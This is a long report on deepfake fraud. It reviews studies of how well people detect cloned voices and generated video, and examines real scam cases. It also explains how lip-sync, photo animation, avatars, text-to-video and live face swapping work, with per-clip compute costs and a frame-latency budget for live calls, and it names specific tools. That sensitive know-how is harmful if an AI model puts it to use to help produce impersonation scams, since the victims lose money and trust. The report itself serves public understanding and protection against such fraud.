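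In November 2026, Tang and Groh again tested whether listeners hear a clone as the person it copies, and their result looks much less alarming than Barrington's. Their 1,290 listeners compared real recordings of 100 American public figures with other real recordings, with clones and with different speakers. They judged a clone and its source to be the same person in only 59% of responses, but they matched genuine pairs only 69% of the time. Those pairs came from different interviews and podcasts, where one person can sound quite different, while Barrington's speakers had all recorded themselves through the same web application. Listeners matched clones less often than genuine recordings by about 10 percentage points in Tang and Groh's study and about 17 in Barrington's (comparing medians), so much of the apparent conflict comes from the real recordings rather than from the clones.

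The same data are a reason for caution about developers' own scores, because a clone can score as very similar to its source and still sound like someone else. Mikheev and colleagues, like many others, rated their clones by cosine similarity. Tang and Groh found that software that scores similarity this way did not fully predict what people heard. At high similarity scores, listeners accepted synthetic voices less often than the results for real voices would suggest.

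These experiments partly support Lyu's claim that voice cloning has passed an "indistinguishable threshold". The claim holds reasonably well for a short clip of a stranger reading prepared text. But it overstates how well clones reproduce a particular speaker's identity, because listeners still notice a difference between a clone and a genuine recording often enough to affect the results.

### Where clones fail

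Unscripted speech is the best-documented weakness of cloned voices. In a follow-up test in Barrington and colleagues' study, 30 listeners had a median accuracy of 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the test was too small to separate the two effects. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) used clips of 6 to 12 seconds and still found a difference. Its 28 Spanish listeners recognised 71% of fakes based on Spanish interviews but only 51% of those based on audiobooks. People who talk freely hesitate, restart and swallow words, and a model working from a transcript has to supply the timing itself.

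This weakness matters more in a conversation than in a voice message. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A scammer who has only prepared clips can't answer them. Software that converts a caller's voice live would avoid the problem, because a person would supply the words and timing.

It is harder to assess how well clones convey emotion. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that clones often don't accurately reproduce the way pitch moves in natural speech, which carries much of a speaker's feeling. ElevenLabs now advertises v4 as its most emotive model and offers tags to control delivery. This is the company's own claim rather than a test result, and most of the listening experiments used calm sentences. Sobbing or screaming might expose a clone's limits, or it might hide them, because crying distorts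 a real voice too.

The evidence on accents conflicts. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* raises the possibility that cloning models smooth out accents and speaking styles towards a common norm. But in a study described in PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, listeners rated the clones' regional accents as slightly stronger than the originals. The result probably depends on the model and the accent. Lavan and colleagues used only voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents, so their findings do not show how well cloning works for, say, a Nigerian or Glaswegian speaker.

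The number of languages a cloning tool supports reveals little about its quality in the smaller ones. Clark and colleagues report that ZONOS3-Mini has an average word error rate of 6.7% across its 55 language sets, meaning that speech-recognition software got about one word in fifteen wrong when it transcribed the output. Each set counts equally, so the average could hide serious failures. If 50 sets had an error rate of 4%, the other five could average 34% without changing the overall figure. The measure also doesn't show whether the voice resembles the person being cloned. However, a poor clone may pass in a language the listener doesn't know, since Spanish listeners judging whether Japanese clips were real or fake did only slightly better than chance across both kinds. Developers are also working on clones that speak a language the original person does not, as in *X-Voice* (2026), which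 covers 30 languages. The fake Olga Loiek already did this in Mandarin in 2024.

Researchers usually clone voices from clean recordings. López-Jareño and colleagues excluded recordings with background noise, music or interruptions, and Lavan and colleagues used a speech database made for research. A scammer working from a few seconds of a birthday video would have worse material. The published detection rates therefore describe clones made under good conditions, and an average scammer's clone may well be easier to recognise as fake.

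### A frightened listener on a phone line

None of these experiments tested a relative's cloned voice over the telephone. An ordinary phone line discards much of the high-frequency detail in speech, which could hide a clone's flaws and also remove some of what distinguishes one person's voice from another's. The clone could still be easy to understand. In the study PsyPost reported, clones were easier to follow than the original speakers in noise, including for older listeners and through a filter that imitated a cochlear implant. Background noise on the line is not a useful warning either. Barrington's listeners often mentioned it as a clue, but it had no significant effect on how well they did.

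In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) came closest to imitating a scam call. They wrote four openings, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had one human speaker and one AI voice deliver each in a calm and an urgent tone. The 22 participants correctly classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips as human or AI. Guessing would give about 50%, so they may have heard real differences and drawn the wrong conclusions from them. The low score could also easily be a peculiarity of the recordings, which used only two human speakers and two AI voices. The AI voices were generic ones from a commercial service, Play.ht, so the experiment is relevant to calls from a fake official but not to calls that imitate a daughter's voice.

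Participants in the naturalness tests had advantages over a scam victim because they knew that some voices were artificial, could concentrate on the sound and had nothing to lose by answering "fake". Barrington and colleagues expect people to be less attentive in real life and therefore easier to fool. Müller and Choong found no meaningful effect of age, but their age analysis covered only people aged 18 to 49, which leaves out the older people many phone scams target. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that older participants in an earlier game were more easily deceived.

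Training may not help much. Players in Müller and Choong's game improved from 67% to 71% as they received feedback on each answer, and then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners got no better at telling those voices from human ones.

A parent has the advantage over these listeners of knowing the child's voice well, but how much this helps is uncertain. In the Spanish experiment, listeners were right about 77% of the interview clips when they knew the celebrity's voice and 74% when they did not, a difference that was not significant. But listeners know a celebrity's voice less well than a parent knows a child's. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* found that people who knew each other rated clones of the other's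 voice as no more trustworthy than recordings, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. This suggests that people notice imperfections in a voice they know well, at least when they are calm and the sound is good, but it does not show what they would notice in two seconds of crying.

### Indore and Martinez

Two cases in the AI Incident Database show how little evidence usually survives from such a call. One, from Atherton's February list, involves a play school owner in Indore, India. The fraudster reportedly posed as her cousin, who works for the police in Uttar Pradesh, said a friend needed urgent heart surgery and persuaded her to send money through QR codes. The database's *Unknown scammers in India* page shows that the entry, Incident 1339, is based on a single news report and lists the tool as "Unknown voice cloning technology". The entry's summary mentions no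 recording of the call.

Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, gave a much fuller account of her own case in *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her written testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing. She recalls that a man rang one morning in May, said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. He then put on a crying woman who said she was sorry. "IT WAS HER VOICE", Del Mastro wrote. Over the next five and a half hours the man threatened to kill or sell her daughter, and Del Mastro and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico in four payments. She learned the truth when she finally rang her daughter, who was at work.

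Del Mastro reports hearing the voice only twice. The second time, about four hours into the call, she heard "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". Those words would cost less than a cent to generate, and two short clips would cover everything she attributes to her daughter. Men's voices made the demands and kept her on the line for the rest of the day.

The testimony fits a clone, but it also fits an accomplice crying into the phone, a method fake kidnappers used before voice cloning existed. In Tang and Groh's study, calm listeners who heard two real people of the same sex and a similar age and accent mistook them for one person in 26% of responses. A terrified mother who has just heard that her daughter is a hostage could make the same mistake with a stranger's sobs. Her certainty is good evidence that the voice was convincing, but it doesn't establish how the scammers produced it.

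Her testimony mentions neither AI nor a recording. Accounts by others claim, with varying confidence, that the scammers used AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* relies on one report, from the San Francisco station KGO, and states that AI was "reportedly" used. It names only generic developers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology. *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss*, an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, states without qualification that the scammers used voice cloning. The entry is labelled "AI generated". In coverage by Good Morning America, the anti-scam campaigner Erin West explained that criminals can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. She was describing what the technology can do and does not appear to have examined this call.

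With a recording of the call, an analyst could have compared the voice with the daughter's real one and looked for traces of synthesis, although Müller and Choong caution that detection software often does badly with systems that are new to it. Few people record calls from unknown numbers, and fewer would think to do so when told of a kidnapping. Phones do keep voice messages, however. In a Hong Kong case from July 2026, scammers took over a man's WhatsApp account and sent his son messages in what sounded like the father's voice, and the son reportedly lost more than HK$10 million. The description of that case, Incident 1648, on the AI Incident Database's *Victims of impersonation scams* page does not mention anyone analysing the messages.

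## How a recorded fake video is made and what it costs

Most of the scams that Atherton cited in February used recorded video advertisements, so the scammers could discard failed attempts before anyone saw them. Scammers have four main ways to make such a video. They can change the mouth in real footage, animate a single photograph, use an online service that supplies a digital presenter, or have a model generate the whole scene from a written description. The soundtrack is often a cloned voice, which costs a few cents.

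### Changing the mouth in real footage

Lip-sync requires a real video of the person and a recording of the new words. Software finds the face in each frame, removes the area around the mouth and uses a neural network to fill the gap with lips and teeth that match the sound at that moment. It then blends the patch into the frame. The room, clothes, lighting and hands stay as the camera recorded them.

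Since most of the picture is real, the faults tend to appear around the mouth. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities judge deepfakes, checked more than 1,000 altered clips for faults such as distorted mouth interiors, visible edges around the altered area, flicker, and lips out of time with the sound. Gestures can also reveal a fake, because the speaker's hands and eyebrows still follow the rhythm of the original speech.

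A small experiment in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) suggests that fakes are much harder to spot when the lips match the altered audio. Ten people in their twenties correctly identified 92% of real videos. They caught 87% to 88% of fakes with spliced audio and no lip-sync, but only 35% to 37% of those in which a program called Wav2Lip had matched the lips to the new words. The rates are imprecise with only ten viewers, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Wav2Lip dates from 2020, so software that could fool many viewers was available well before the frauds in the February roundup.

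Lip-sync takes some skill, mostly in choosing footage where the face is clearly visible and turned towards the camera. Such footage of politicians and newsreaders is plentiful. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) lists FaceFusion, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that combines lip-sync with face swapping. A beginner would have to install and run it, whereas a hosted service needs only an upload. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a blog that linked to supposed guides to choosing people to impersonate, writing scripts and imitating voices. Some newcomers evidently want instruction, but the blog doesn't show how many go on to make a usable fake.

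### Animating a photograph or using an avatar

To animate a photo, a scammer needs one picture of the person and a soundtrack. The software stores the face's appearance separately from its movement, which, Lyu explains, lets a model apply the same movements to different people. A neural network predicts from the sound how the lips, eyes and head should move, and the program redraws the face in each new position. According to Hasan and colleagues, VASA-1, a Microsoft research system, can do this in real time while controlling gaze and emotion.

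The output is usually a head-and-shoulders shot. A photograph shows one expression from one angle, so the software must generate the rest, such as teeth behind closed lips or the side of a turning head. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), which presents a collection of fake talking-head videos, notes that close-ups expose faults in these details more directly than face swaps, which keep a real background and alter less of the frame. Thirty viewers rated silent clips from four collections, and the paper's own clips scored highest but averaged only 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 4.

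An avatar service produces a similar result and takes less skill than any other method. The customer types a script and chooses a presenter, and the service generates the speech and the moving face. The presenter may be a stock figure that many customers use or a double made from a recording of one person. HeyGen, whose logo appeared on some of the fake Olga Loiek videos, is one such service. The presenter typically has a stiff posture and repeats gestures, and viewers may have seen the same presenter in another advertisement.

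Commercial services may block some content or ask customers to verify that they own a likeness, as *What I See is What I Hear* points out. The ownership check matters much less if the scammer uses a stock presenter, because the fraud then doesn't depend on a real person's identity.

The TikTok wellness accounts in Incident 1359, which Atherton cited in February, may be an example. *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (2025), by the American media watchdog Media Matters, describes one woman who claimed in different videos to be a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of Korea's highest-paid plastic surgeon. A reverse image search found her in the same position and nearly identical clothes in material from other brands. Media Matters concluded that deepfake technology had almost certainly generated her. A stock avatar would explain the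 match, but so would ordinary stock footage with a new soundtrack. The article says sellers of weight-loss products were already using stock photographs of doctors in 2021.

### Generating the whole scene

Text-to-video models and many photo-animation systems use a method called diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to real videos, from a light grain to complete static, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new video, the software starts from static and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a clear video remains. The network has learned from videos paired with descriptions, so a new description can steer each step. Flow-matching voice models do something very similar with a spectrogram.

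The model has to handle many frames together, or a face would change from one moment to the next. At 24 frames a second, five seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels contain about 330 million colour values. Developers therefore compress the video and run the diffusion process on the smaller version. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) gives the compression ratio of LTX-Video, an open model from Lightricks, as 192 to 1, which would leave about 1.7 million values.

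The user provides a written description and, with some models, a picture for the first frame. Google's Veo 3 also generates background sound and dialogue that matches the speaker's lips, so a single request can produce a complete scene. The clips are short, so a 30-second advertisement may need several, and the face, room or voice can change slightly at each join. Errors are also common in hands and moving objects.

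Lyu wrote in December 2025 that Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 had pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero". That seems right for making a video of a person talking, but making a good one still takes judgment, or at least patience. The five designers who prepared clips for Sarfraz and colleagues generated several versions of each and kept the best.

Impersonating a specific person is harder than Lyu's description implies. A prompt for a grey-haired politician at a desk won't produce the premier of Western Australia. A model may be able to reproduce very famous faces from its training data. In February 2026, Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly generated a video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that drew complaints from Hollywood. Atherton listed it in his May roundup as Incident 1377. To imitate a regional politician or a local doctor, a scammer would probably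 have to supply a photograph, and a hosted service can refuse to animate it.

### What thirty seconds of video cost

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides figures on computing time. The researchers used seven models to generate five-second clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They ran the three open-weight models on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor with 141 GB of memory.

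Few newcomers would buy such a processor, but they could rent one. The table assumes a rent of $4 an hour, which is an illustrative figure, and six clips joined into a 30-second advertisement. For Wan 2.2, the calculation is:

6 clips × 33 minutes ÷ 60 × $4 = $13.20

The viewer rating is an Elo score that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculated in August 2026. A higher score means people tend to prefer a model's clips when comparing them with another model's.

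| Open-weight model | Released | Viewer rating | Time per clip | 30-second advertisement | Twenty versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 1,106 | 33 minutes | $13.20 | $264 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | November 2025 | 1,016 | 12 minutes | $4.80 | $96 |
| LTX 2.3 (Lightricks) | March 2026 | 1,120 | 3 minutes | $1.20 | $24 |

These costs assume that every first attempt is usable. Someone who kept one clip in four would pay about $53 for the advertisement with Wan 2.2 and about $5 with LTX 2.3. The cost of computing seems to have fallen quickly. LTX 2.3 came out eight months after Wan 2.2 and needed one-eleventh of the time. Part of the saving comes from distillation, extra training that lets a model finish in fewer steps. Shykula and colleagues used a distilled LTX 2.3, but the rating may be for the slower full version, so the table could overstate the distilled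 version's quality.

Lip-sync should be much cheaper, because the software redraws only part of the face. Hasan and colleagues describe FaceFusion as a real-time system. If that means one second of processing for each second of video, a 30-second advertisement would cost about 3 cents on the same rented processor. The cloned voice would add about 6 cents at ElevenLabs' price for the model that Lavan and colleagues tested. Twenty versions with different scripts could all use the same footage and would cost about $1.80. This suits the practice Atherton described, in which scammers adjust clips according to what draws clicks.

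Hosted services may charge by the second, sell credits or require a subscription. At an assumed price of 50 cents a second, which is not any company's list price, the advertisement would cost $15 and twenty versions would cost $300. The rented processor costs 44 cents per second of video with Wan 2.2 and 4 cents with LTX 2.3. At the assumed price, a hosted service would therefore cost only slightly more than running a slow open-weight model like Wan 2.2, and the customer wouldn't have to set one up.

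Videos from hosted models also look somewhat better. Shykula and colleagues tested four hosted models, Alibaba's Wan 2.6, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0, which had ratings from 1,185 to 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Grok Imagine, the top-rated model, to LTX 2.3 about 64% of the time. Wan 2.6 is closed, although anyone can download the older Wan 2.2.

All seven models date from between July 2025 and March 2026. Veo 3.1 had already replaced the Veo 3 that Lyu mentioned, and a scammer in December 2026 may well have a newer model than any of these. The ratings and viewer tests therefore show how good video was in early 2026 and probably understate what is possible now.

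In the same project, the researchers requested clips for 200 real videos from each of the four hosted services, and the services rejected six of the 800 requests. The requests described what people looked like and did not try to copy anyone in particular, so the low refusal rate is little evidence of how the services treat impersonation. The researchers did not request official statements, such as press briefings, to stay within the platform's terms. A scammer would not be deterred by those terms, and many investment advertisements imitate official statements.

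Video remains harder than voice to produce privately. A small voice-cloning model can run on a phone, while these video models took minutes per clip on one of the more powerful processors available. Smaller or compressed versions can run on a good gaming computer, usually more slowly or at lower quality. But the cost is small either way. Even the $264 for twenty versions with Wan 2.2 is less than the $400 the fake Roger Cook asked each investor for.

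### Whether viewers can tell

Shykula and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which of their clips were fake, playing them without sound. Viewers recognised 76.0% of the real videos as real and 52.6% of the generated ones as fake, a rate the researchers describe as near chance.

The viewers missed almost half of the generated videos and called 24% of the real ones fake. Their average accuracy across the two kinds was about 64%, where guessing would give 50%, so it goes too far to say that they couldn't tell the difference.

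The fakes were still harder to recognise than older kinds. In the same study, people caught 74.5% of fakes from Celeb-DF++, which contains face swaps and talking faces, and 69.8% from DeepSpeak v2, which includes lip-sync and avatars. Nine detection programs trained on an older set of altered faces also did badly, scoring between 44 and 70 on a measure where 50 is chance, compared with 76 to 94 on Celeb-DF++. This fits Lyu's observation that new models no longer produce the flicker and warping that once gave deepfakes away.

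Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of 8 to 12 seconds, again without sound. The participants correctly identified 64% of the real clips, 43% of those Veo 3 generated from text and 79% of those generated from a still image. The study included only six clips per generation method, and the researchers used different models for different methods, so the gap may reflect the models as much as the methods. The clips showed film scenes, historical footage and landscapes rather than people selling investments.

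The image result matters because a scammer who wants a particular person's face usually has to start from a picture. Shykula and colleagues generated clips from both text and images with the open-weight models, but only from text with the hosted ones, so the most realistic models have been tested mainly on invented people. Viewers who accept a video of an unknown man at a lectern may not accept a copy of their own premier.

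Sound may help viewers spot fakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that 195 people, who judged about four videos each, recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether a fake had fooled them. Hasan and colleagues tested 271 people on silent videos and report poor results against the best fakes, even though 73% of the participants had used AI tools.

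In February 2026, Heiding considered voice cloning already excellent but thought video had room to improve. For short clips of strangers, video has largely caught up. Viewers caught 53% of the DF26 fakes, while listeners caught 61% of the voice clones in Barrington's study and 71% of the fakes in Müller and Choong's game. The tests differ too much to prove that video is now ahead. Heiding's view is still reasonable for a longer advertisement in which a familiar person speaks, because the face, hands, lips and voice must all stay convincing together, which is harder than what most of these experiments tested.

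As in the voice tests, these viewers knew that some clips might be fake, and Sarfraz and colleagues also let them replay each clip as often as they liked. Detection rates are probably lower in ordinary use, so an older lip-sync tool may be good enough to fool people.

### Roger Cook and the lipedema cream

The Roger Cook advertisement shows how hard it is to tell from a published description how a fake video was made. The fake premier spoke to the camera from behind a dark wooden desk, in what was meant to look like his office, and said that $400 would earn an average of $19,200 in the first month. Trish Blake, the consumer protection commissioner, told ABC that the lips were out of time with the words and that the hands looked "a bit unusual".

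Those two faults suggest different methods. Mismatched lips are typical of lip-sync over real footage, but lip-sync leaves the hands untouched. Odd hands are more typical of a clip in which software generated the whole body, for example from a photograph of Cook. The lips can drift out of time in that kind of clip too, especially if the scammer added a cloned voice afterwards. The real hands in lip-synced footage might also look strange if their gestures belonged to another speech. A generated body seems slightly more likely to me than lip-sync alone, but I can't be sure from the description.

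A genuine recording of Cook at the same desk and in the same clothes would be strong evidence that the fake was lip-synced. Thai PBS found the original recording for the fake of its newsreaders, but neither ABC nor Lane's *Roger Cook ‘very distressed’ to see himself used in AI deepfake video* mentions one for Cook. The warning Lane quotes says only that the scammers used AI to mimic the premier's "likeness and voice". The AI Incident Database lists the deepfake and voice-cloning technology as unknown. Cook said a close look showed the video was fake, but he understood why a casual viewer might believe it.

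The second case is an advertisement for Svelta Venastra, a cream that supposedly treated lipedema, a painful build-up of fat in the legs. Beth Holland, a patient, saw the ad on Facebook and spent $300 on six bottles because her surgeon, David Amron, seemed to endorse the cream. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1341* names only generic deepfake and synthetic audio technology, but Amron later gave a more detailed account.

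In testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, Amron (2026) said the scammers had combined real footage from his YouTube channel with a "fully AI-generated likeness and voice" of his colleague Karen Herbst. They also used stolen media logos and AI-generated images of celebrities. If he is right, the advertisement mixed at least two methods. The scammers may have changed Amron's lips and voice, or placed an unaltered clip of him where it looked like an endorsement. They could have made the fake Herbst from a photograph, with an avatar service or with a video model, but he did not specify which in his testimony.

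Today's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake* (2025) gives a partly different account, reporting that the scammers took footage of both Amron and the celebrities from the web and digitally manipulated it, which suggests lip-sync for all of them. The two accounts can't both be exact about the celebrities, and only the advertisement itself could show which is closer. Amron's web developer investigated the company behind the cream, but neither account describes a technical examination of the video.

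A similar British case has much clearer evidence. Full Fact traced a TikTok video of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health, to his appearance at a Public Health England conference. Someone had altered the footage to make him appear to discuss a supposed menopause symptom called "thermometer leg" and recommend a supplement. The video drew more than 365,000 views. Lip-sync with a cloned voice best fits the evidence, because the original footage survives and the scammers changed what he appeared to say. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1397* also describes altered footage and cloned voices, but doesn't name a product.

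Full Fact found many other fake experts promoting products from the same company, Wellness Nest, which denied any connection with the accounts. According to The Guardian's *AI deepfakes of real doctors spreading health misinformation on social media* (2025), all of those deepfakes involved real footage. Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, called the fake of himself "an amazing imitation", while a cruder one gave the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich both an American and a British accent. The videos promoting Wellness Nest show that scammers could reach a large audience by altering existing recordings, without a model that generates a whole scene. However, these videos entered the database after the February roundup, and scammers may have used other methods for the advertisements Atherton cited.

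## How faces and voices are changed during a live call

During a live call, the operator (the person whose face the software alters) cannot redo a take, as they could for a recorded advertisement, and must answer whatever the victim asks. The software must finish altering each frame before the next one is due, which at 25 frames a second gives it 40 milliseconds per frame. Most of the video models used to make recorded fakes are far too slow for this. LTX 2.3, the fastest of the open-weight models that Shykula and colleagues timed, took three minutes to make five seconds of video, so it would need to run 36 times faster to keep up with a call.

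Live tools replace only the operator's face and sometimes the sound of their voice, and keep their real movements, room and lighting.

### Changing the face and the voice

Before the call, face-swapping software turns one or more photographs of the person to be imitated into a list of numbers that describes the face, much as a cloning model summarises a voice. During the call it repeats four steps for every frame. It finds the operator's face, encodes the expression and the angle of the head, generates a face that combines that expression with the other person's identity, and blends the result into the picture. For each pixel in the area around the face, the output is:

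y = m · G(x, z) + (1 − m) · x

Here x is the operator's picture, z is the identity list, and G is the neural network that produces the new face. The mask m is 1 where the new face should cover the old one, 0 where the original picture should stay, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. In training, developers adjust the network until face-recognition software identifies its output as the right person and the expression still matches the operator's.

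Many of the faults in live fakes come from the mask. The hair, ears and neck usually lie outside it, so they are still the operator's own, and the new features can look stretched on a head of a different shape. When a hand passes in front of the face, the mask has to fall to 0 over the hand but not over the rest of the face.

Live voice conversion works on short slices of sound. One network extracts what the operator is saying, and a decoder combines this with a list of numbers describing the imitated person's voice to produce new speech. A converter has to start before the operator finishes a word, whereas text-to-speech cloning starts from a finished script. The new speech keeps the operator's timing and usually much of their accent.

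Published systems show that a computer can do all this fast enough for a live call. *BlazeFace* (Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a face detector that takes less than a millisecond on a phone's graphics processor. *LivePortrait* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 12.8 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming card of its generation. LivePortrait makes a still portrait follow a person's expressions, which requires similar work to a face swap.

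| Step | Time per frame | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the face | 1 ms | BlazeFace, rounded up |
| Encode the expression and generate the face | 12.8 ms | LivePortrait |
| Blend the face and pass the frame to the call | 10 ms | Assumption |
| Total | 23.8 ms | |
| Left over from 40 ms | 16.2 ms | |

The altered voice takes longer to produce than the altered picture. In *StreamVC*, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported a delay of about 71 milliseconds on a Pixel 7 phone, mostly from waiting for enough sound to arrive. The camera may need up to 40 milliseconds to capture a frame, so the altered picture would be ready after about 64 milliseconds. The software could delay the picture by 7 milliseconds to keep the lips in sync with the voice.

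The International Telecommunication Union recommends a one-way delay of no more than about 150 milliseconds for comfortable conversation. The voice conversion would leave 79 milliseconds of that for the network and the calling program. A longer delay would make people talk over each other, but anyone used to video calls would probably blame the connection.

The time budget is optimistic because each team timed its own system separately, on different hardware. A single computer running every step would be slower, and many face-swapping programs add a step to sharpen the new face. If the steps took 60 milliseconds in total and could not overlap, the video would drop to about 17 frames a second.

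### Free programs and Haotian AI

Deep-Live-Cam is the best-known free program for live face swapping. It needs only one photograph, according to Techopedia's *Deep Live Cam*, and it briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects. By November 2024 it had 39,728 GitHub stars, as Ecosyste.ms' *Deep-Live-Cam* records. Stars are bookmarks, so the count reflects curiosity about the program and doesn't measure how many people used it or committed fraud with it.

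The *Deep-Live-Cam* project page tells users to get consent from any real person whose face they use and to label the result as a deepfake. It also suggests using the tool to surprise people on Omegle, a site that connected strangers by video, though labeling the video would defeat that purpose. The developers offer a ready-made version for "non-technical users", so installing it takes little skill.

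Free programs vary in quality. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that an analysis of 17 face-swapping tools found many were still imperfect, but some already produced convincing fakes in real time.

Fraud groups can also pay for live face swapping. Haotian AI, a Chinese-language service, sells it through the messaging app Telegram. The reporter Joseph Cox bought a copy for 404 Media's *HELLO BOSS*, published in May 2026. The anti-scam group ChongLuaDao, whose founder was one of Cox's sources, later republished the article in translation as *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

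Cox paid $1,998 for a year's use and $498 for a custom face, $2,496 in all. The seller took weeks to agree to the sale, but a technician then installed the program remotely in a few minutes, and the company modeled Cox's face from a handful of selfies on the day he sent them. The program needs a good gaming computer, which could easily cost as much again. Prices may have fallen, since Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, a post on a blog about the fraud industry, gave an earlier range of $1,200 to $9,900.

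The results depended heavily on the operator. Tom Cross, a researcher at the security company GetReal, tried it first in a dim hotel room, and Cox's features looked stretched on his differently shaped head. The seller explained that the program swaps only the features, so the operator's face should have a similar shape. Cross's colleague Ian McGrew was a better match. He joined a Microsoft Teams call as Cox over public Wi-Fi at a Starbucks, and Cox was startled to see himself. McGrew could cover his nose and pinch his cheek without disrupting the image, but it warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face.

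The software itself seems to be mostly free. Cross found that it uses inswapper, a face-swapping model from InsightFace that is also part of FaceFusion, the free program that can lip-sync. InsightFace told Cox that its public models are for research only and that it cannot control what anonymous users do with them. Haotian's customers are therefore paying largely for installation, custom faces and someone to answer questions. Kramer also paid for help when he hired a magician to make the fake Biden audio.

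Haotian's income gives a rough idea of how many people buy such help. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, told Cox it had followed more than $4 million into Haotian's wallets since October 2023. At the price he paid, that would be about 1,600 one-year packages in two and a half years. One package might serve a whole office of scammers, and Chainalysis may have missed some wallets. Cox also found at least three competing products, one at a similar price. Even so, the figure suggests a specialist trade with perhaps thousands of customers, far fewer people than "pretty much anybody".

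### Evidence that fraudsters use them

A seller's advertisements show which customers it wants but are weak evidence of what happens on calls. Scammers' recordings of their own calls are better evidence. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a Skype call in which an apparently older man with a greying beard flatters an elderly woman, who laughs and seems to believe him. Its images come from a Telegram channel about fraud. 9to5Mac, summarising a report by Wired, describes similar live calls by the "Yahoo Boys", a loose group of mostly West African romance scammers.

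These recordings show that criminals have changed their faces live on calls with real victims. They are weak evidence of how often the deception works, because a scammer is more likely to share a success than a call in which the victim noticed and hung up.

Official sources add few cases. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator asked about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that the security secretary, Chris Tang, replied that there had been three cases since the start of 2023. In the first, police arrested nine people suspected of using a face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for online loans of HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). The tenfold rise could have started from a very small number, and the study may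 have counted attempts that nobody reported to the police.

A more recent warning from Finland is a better candidate for live fraud. According to the OECD's *Deepfake Scam Calls Impersonate Finnish Police Officers* (2026), criminals posed as well-known officers on Google Meet and persuaded people, especially foreign residents, to reveal their bank credentials. The entry, an AI-generated summary, doesn't specify whether the video was live. Its description suggests a conversation, but an accomplice could have done the talking while a recorded video of the officer played on screen.

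### Arup and the Singapore calls

The most famous deepfake video call was probably pre-recorded rather than live. A Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after joining a video conference with what looked like the company's UK-based finance chief and several colleagues. Police superintendent Baron Chan said the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The scammers had taken video and audio of the executives from YouTube.

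Tech Monitor quotes Chan as saying he believed the fraudster "downloaded videos in advance" and used AI to add fake voices. This is an investigator's reconstruction, which is stronger evidence than a guess but weaker than an analysis of the call itself. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) only that the scammers had used fake voices and images.

The scammers avoided the need for a live conversation by controlling the meeting. Chan said in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that scammers in such meetings usually claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given instructions, so the victim has no chance to ask questions. A recording was apparently convincing enough even though the employee personally knew at least some of the colleagues being impersonated, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

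The scammers prepared more than the video. They first emailed the employee about a secret transaction, which raised suspicion, then used the video conference to overcome the employee's doubts. They had five bank accounts ready to receive 15 transfers and kept the deception going for about a week. The time needed to make the clips is unknown, but the scammers needed footage and a voice for each person they imitated.

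Later accounts have made the call sound more advanced than it was. *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by the security company TEHTRIS, describes the employee as "speaking to an AI-generated imitation" and dates the fraud to 2023, although the victim reported it in January 2024. This suggests that scammers could already hold a live conversation while posing as a finance chief, which the police account contradicts.

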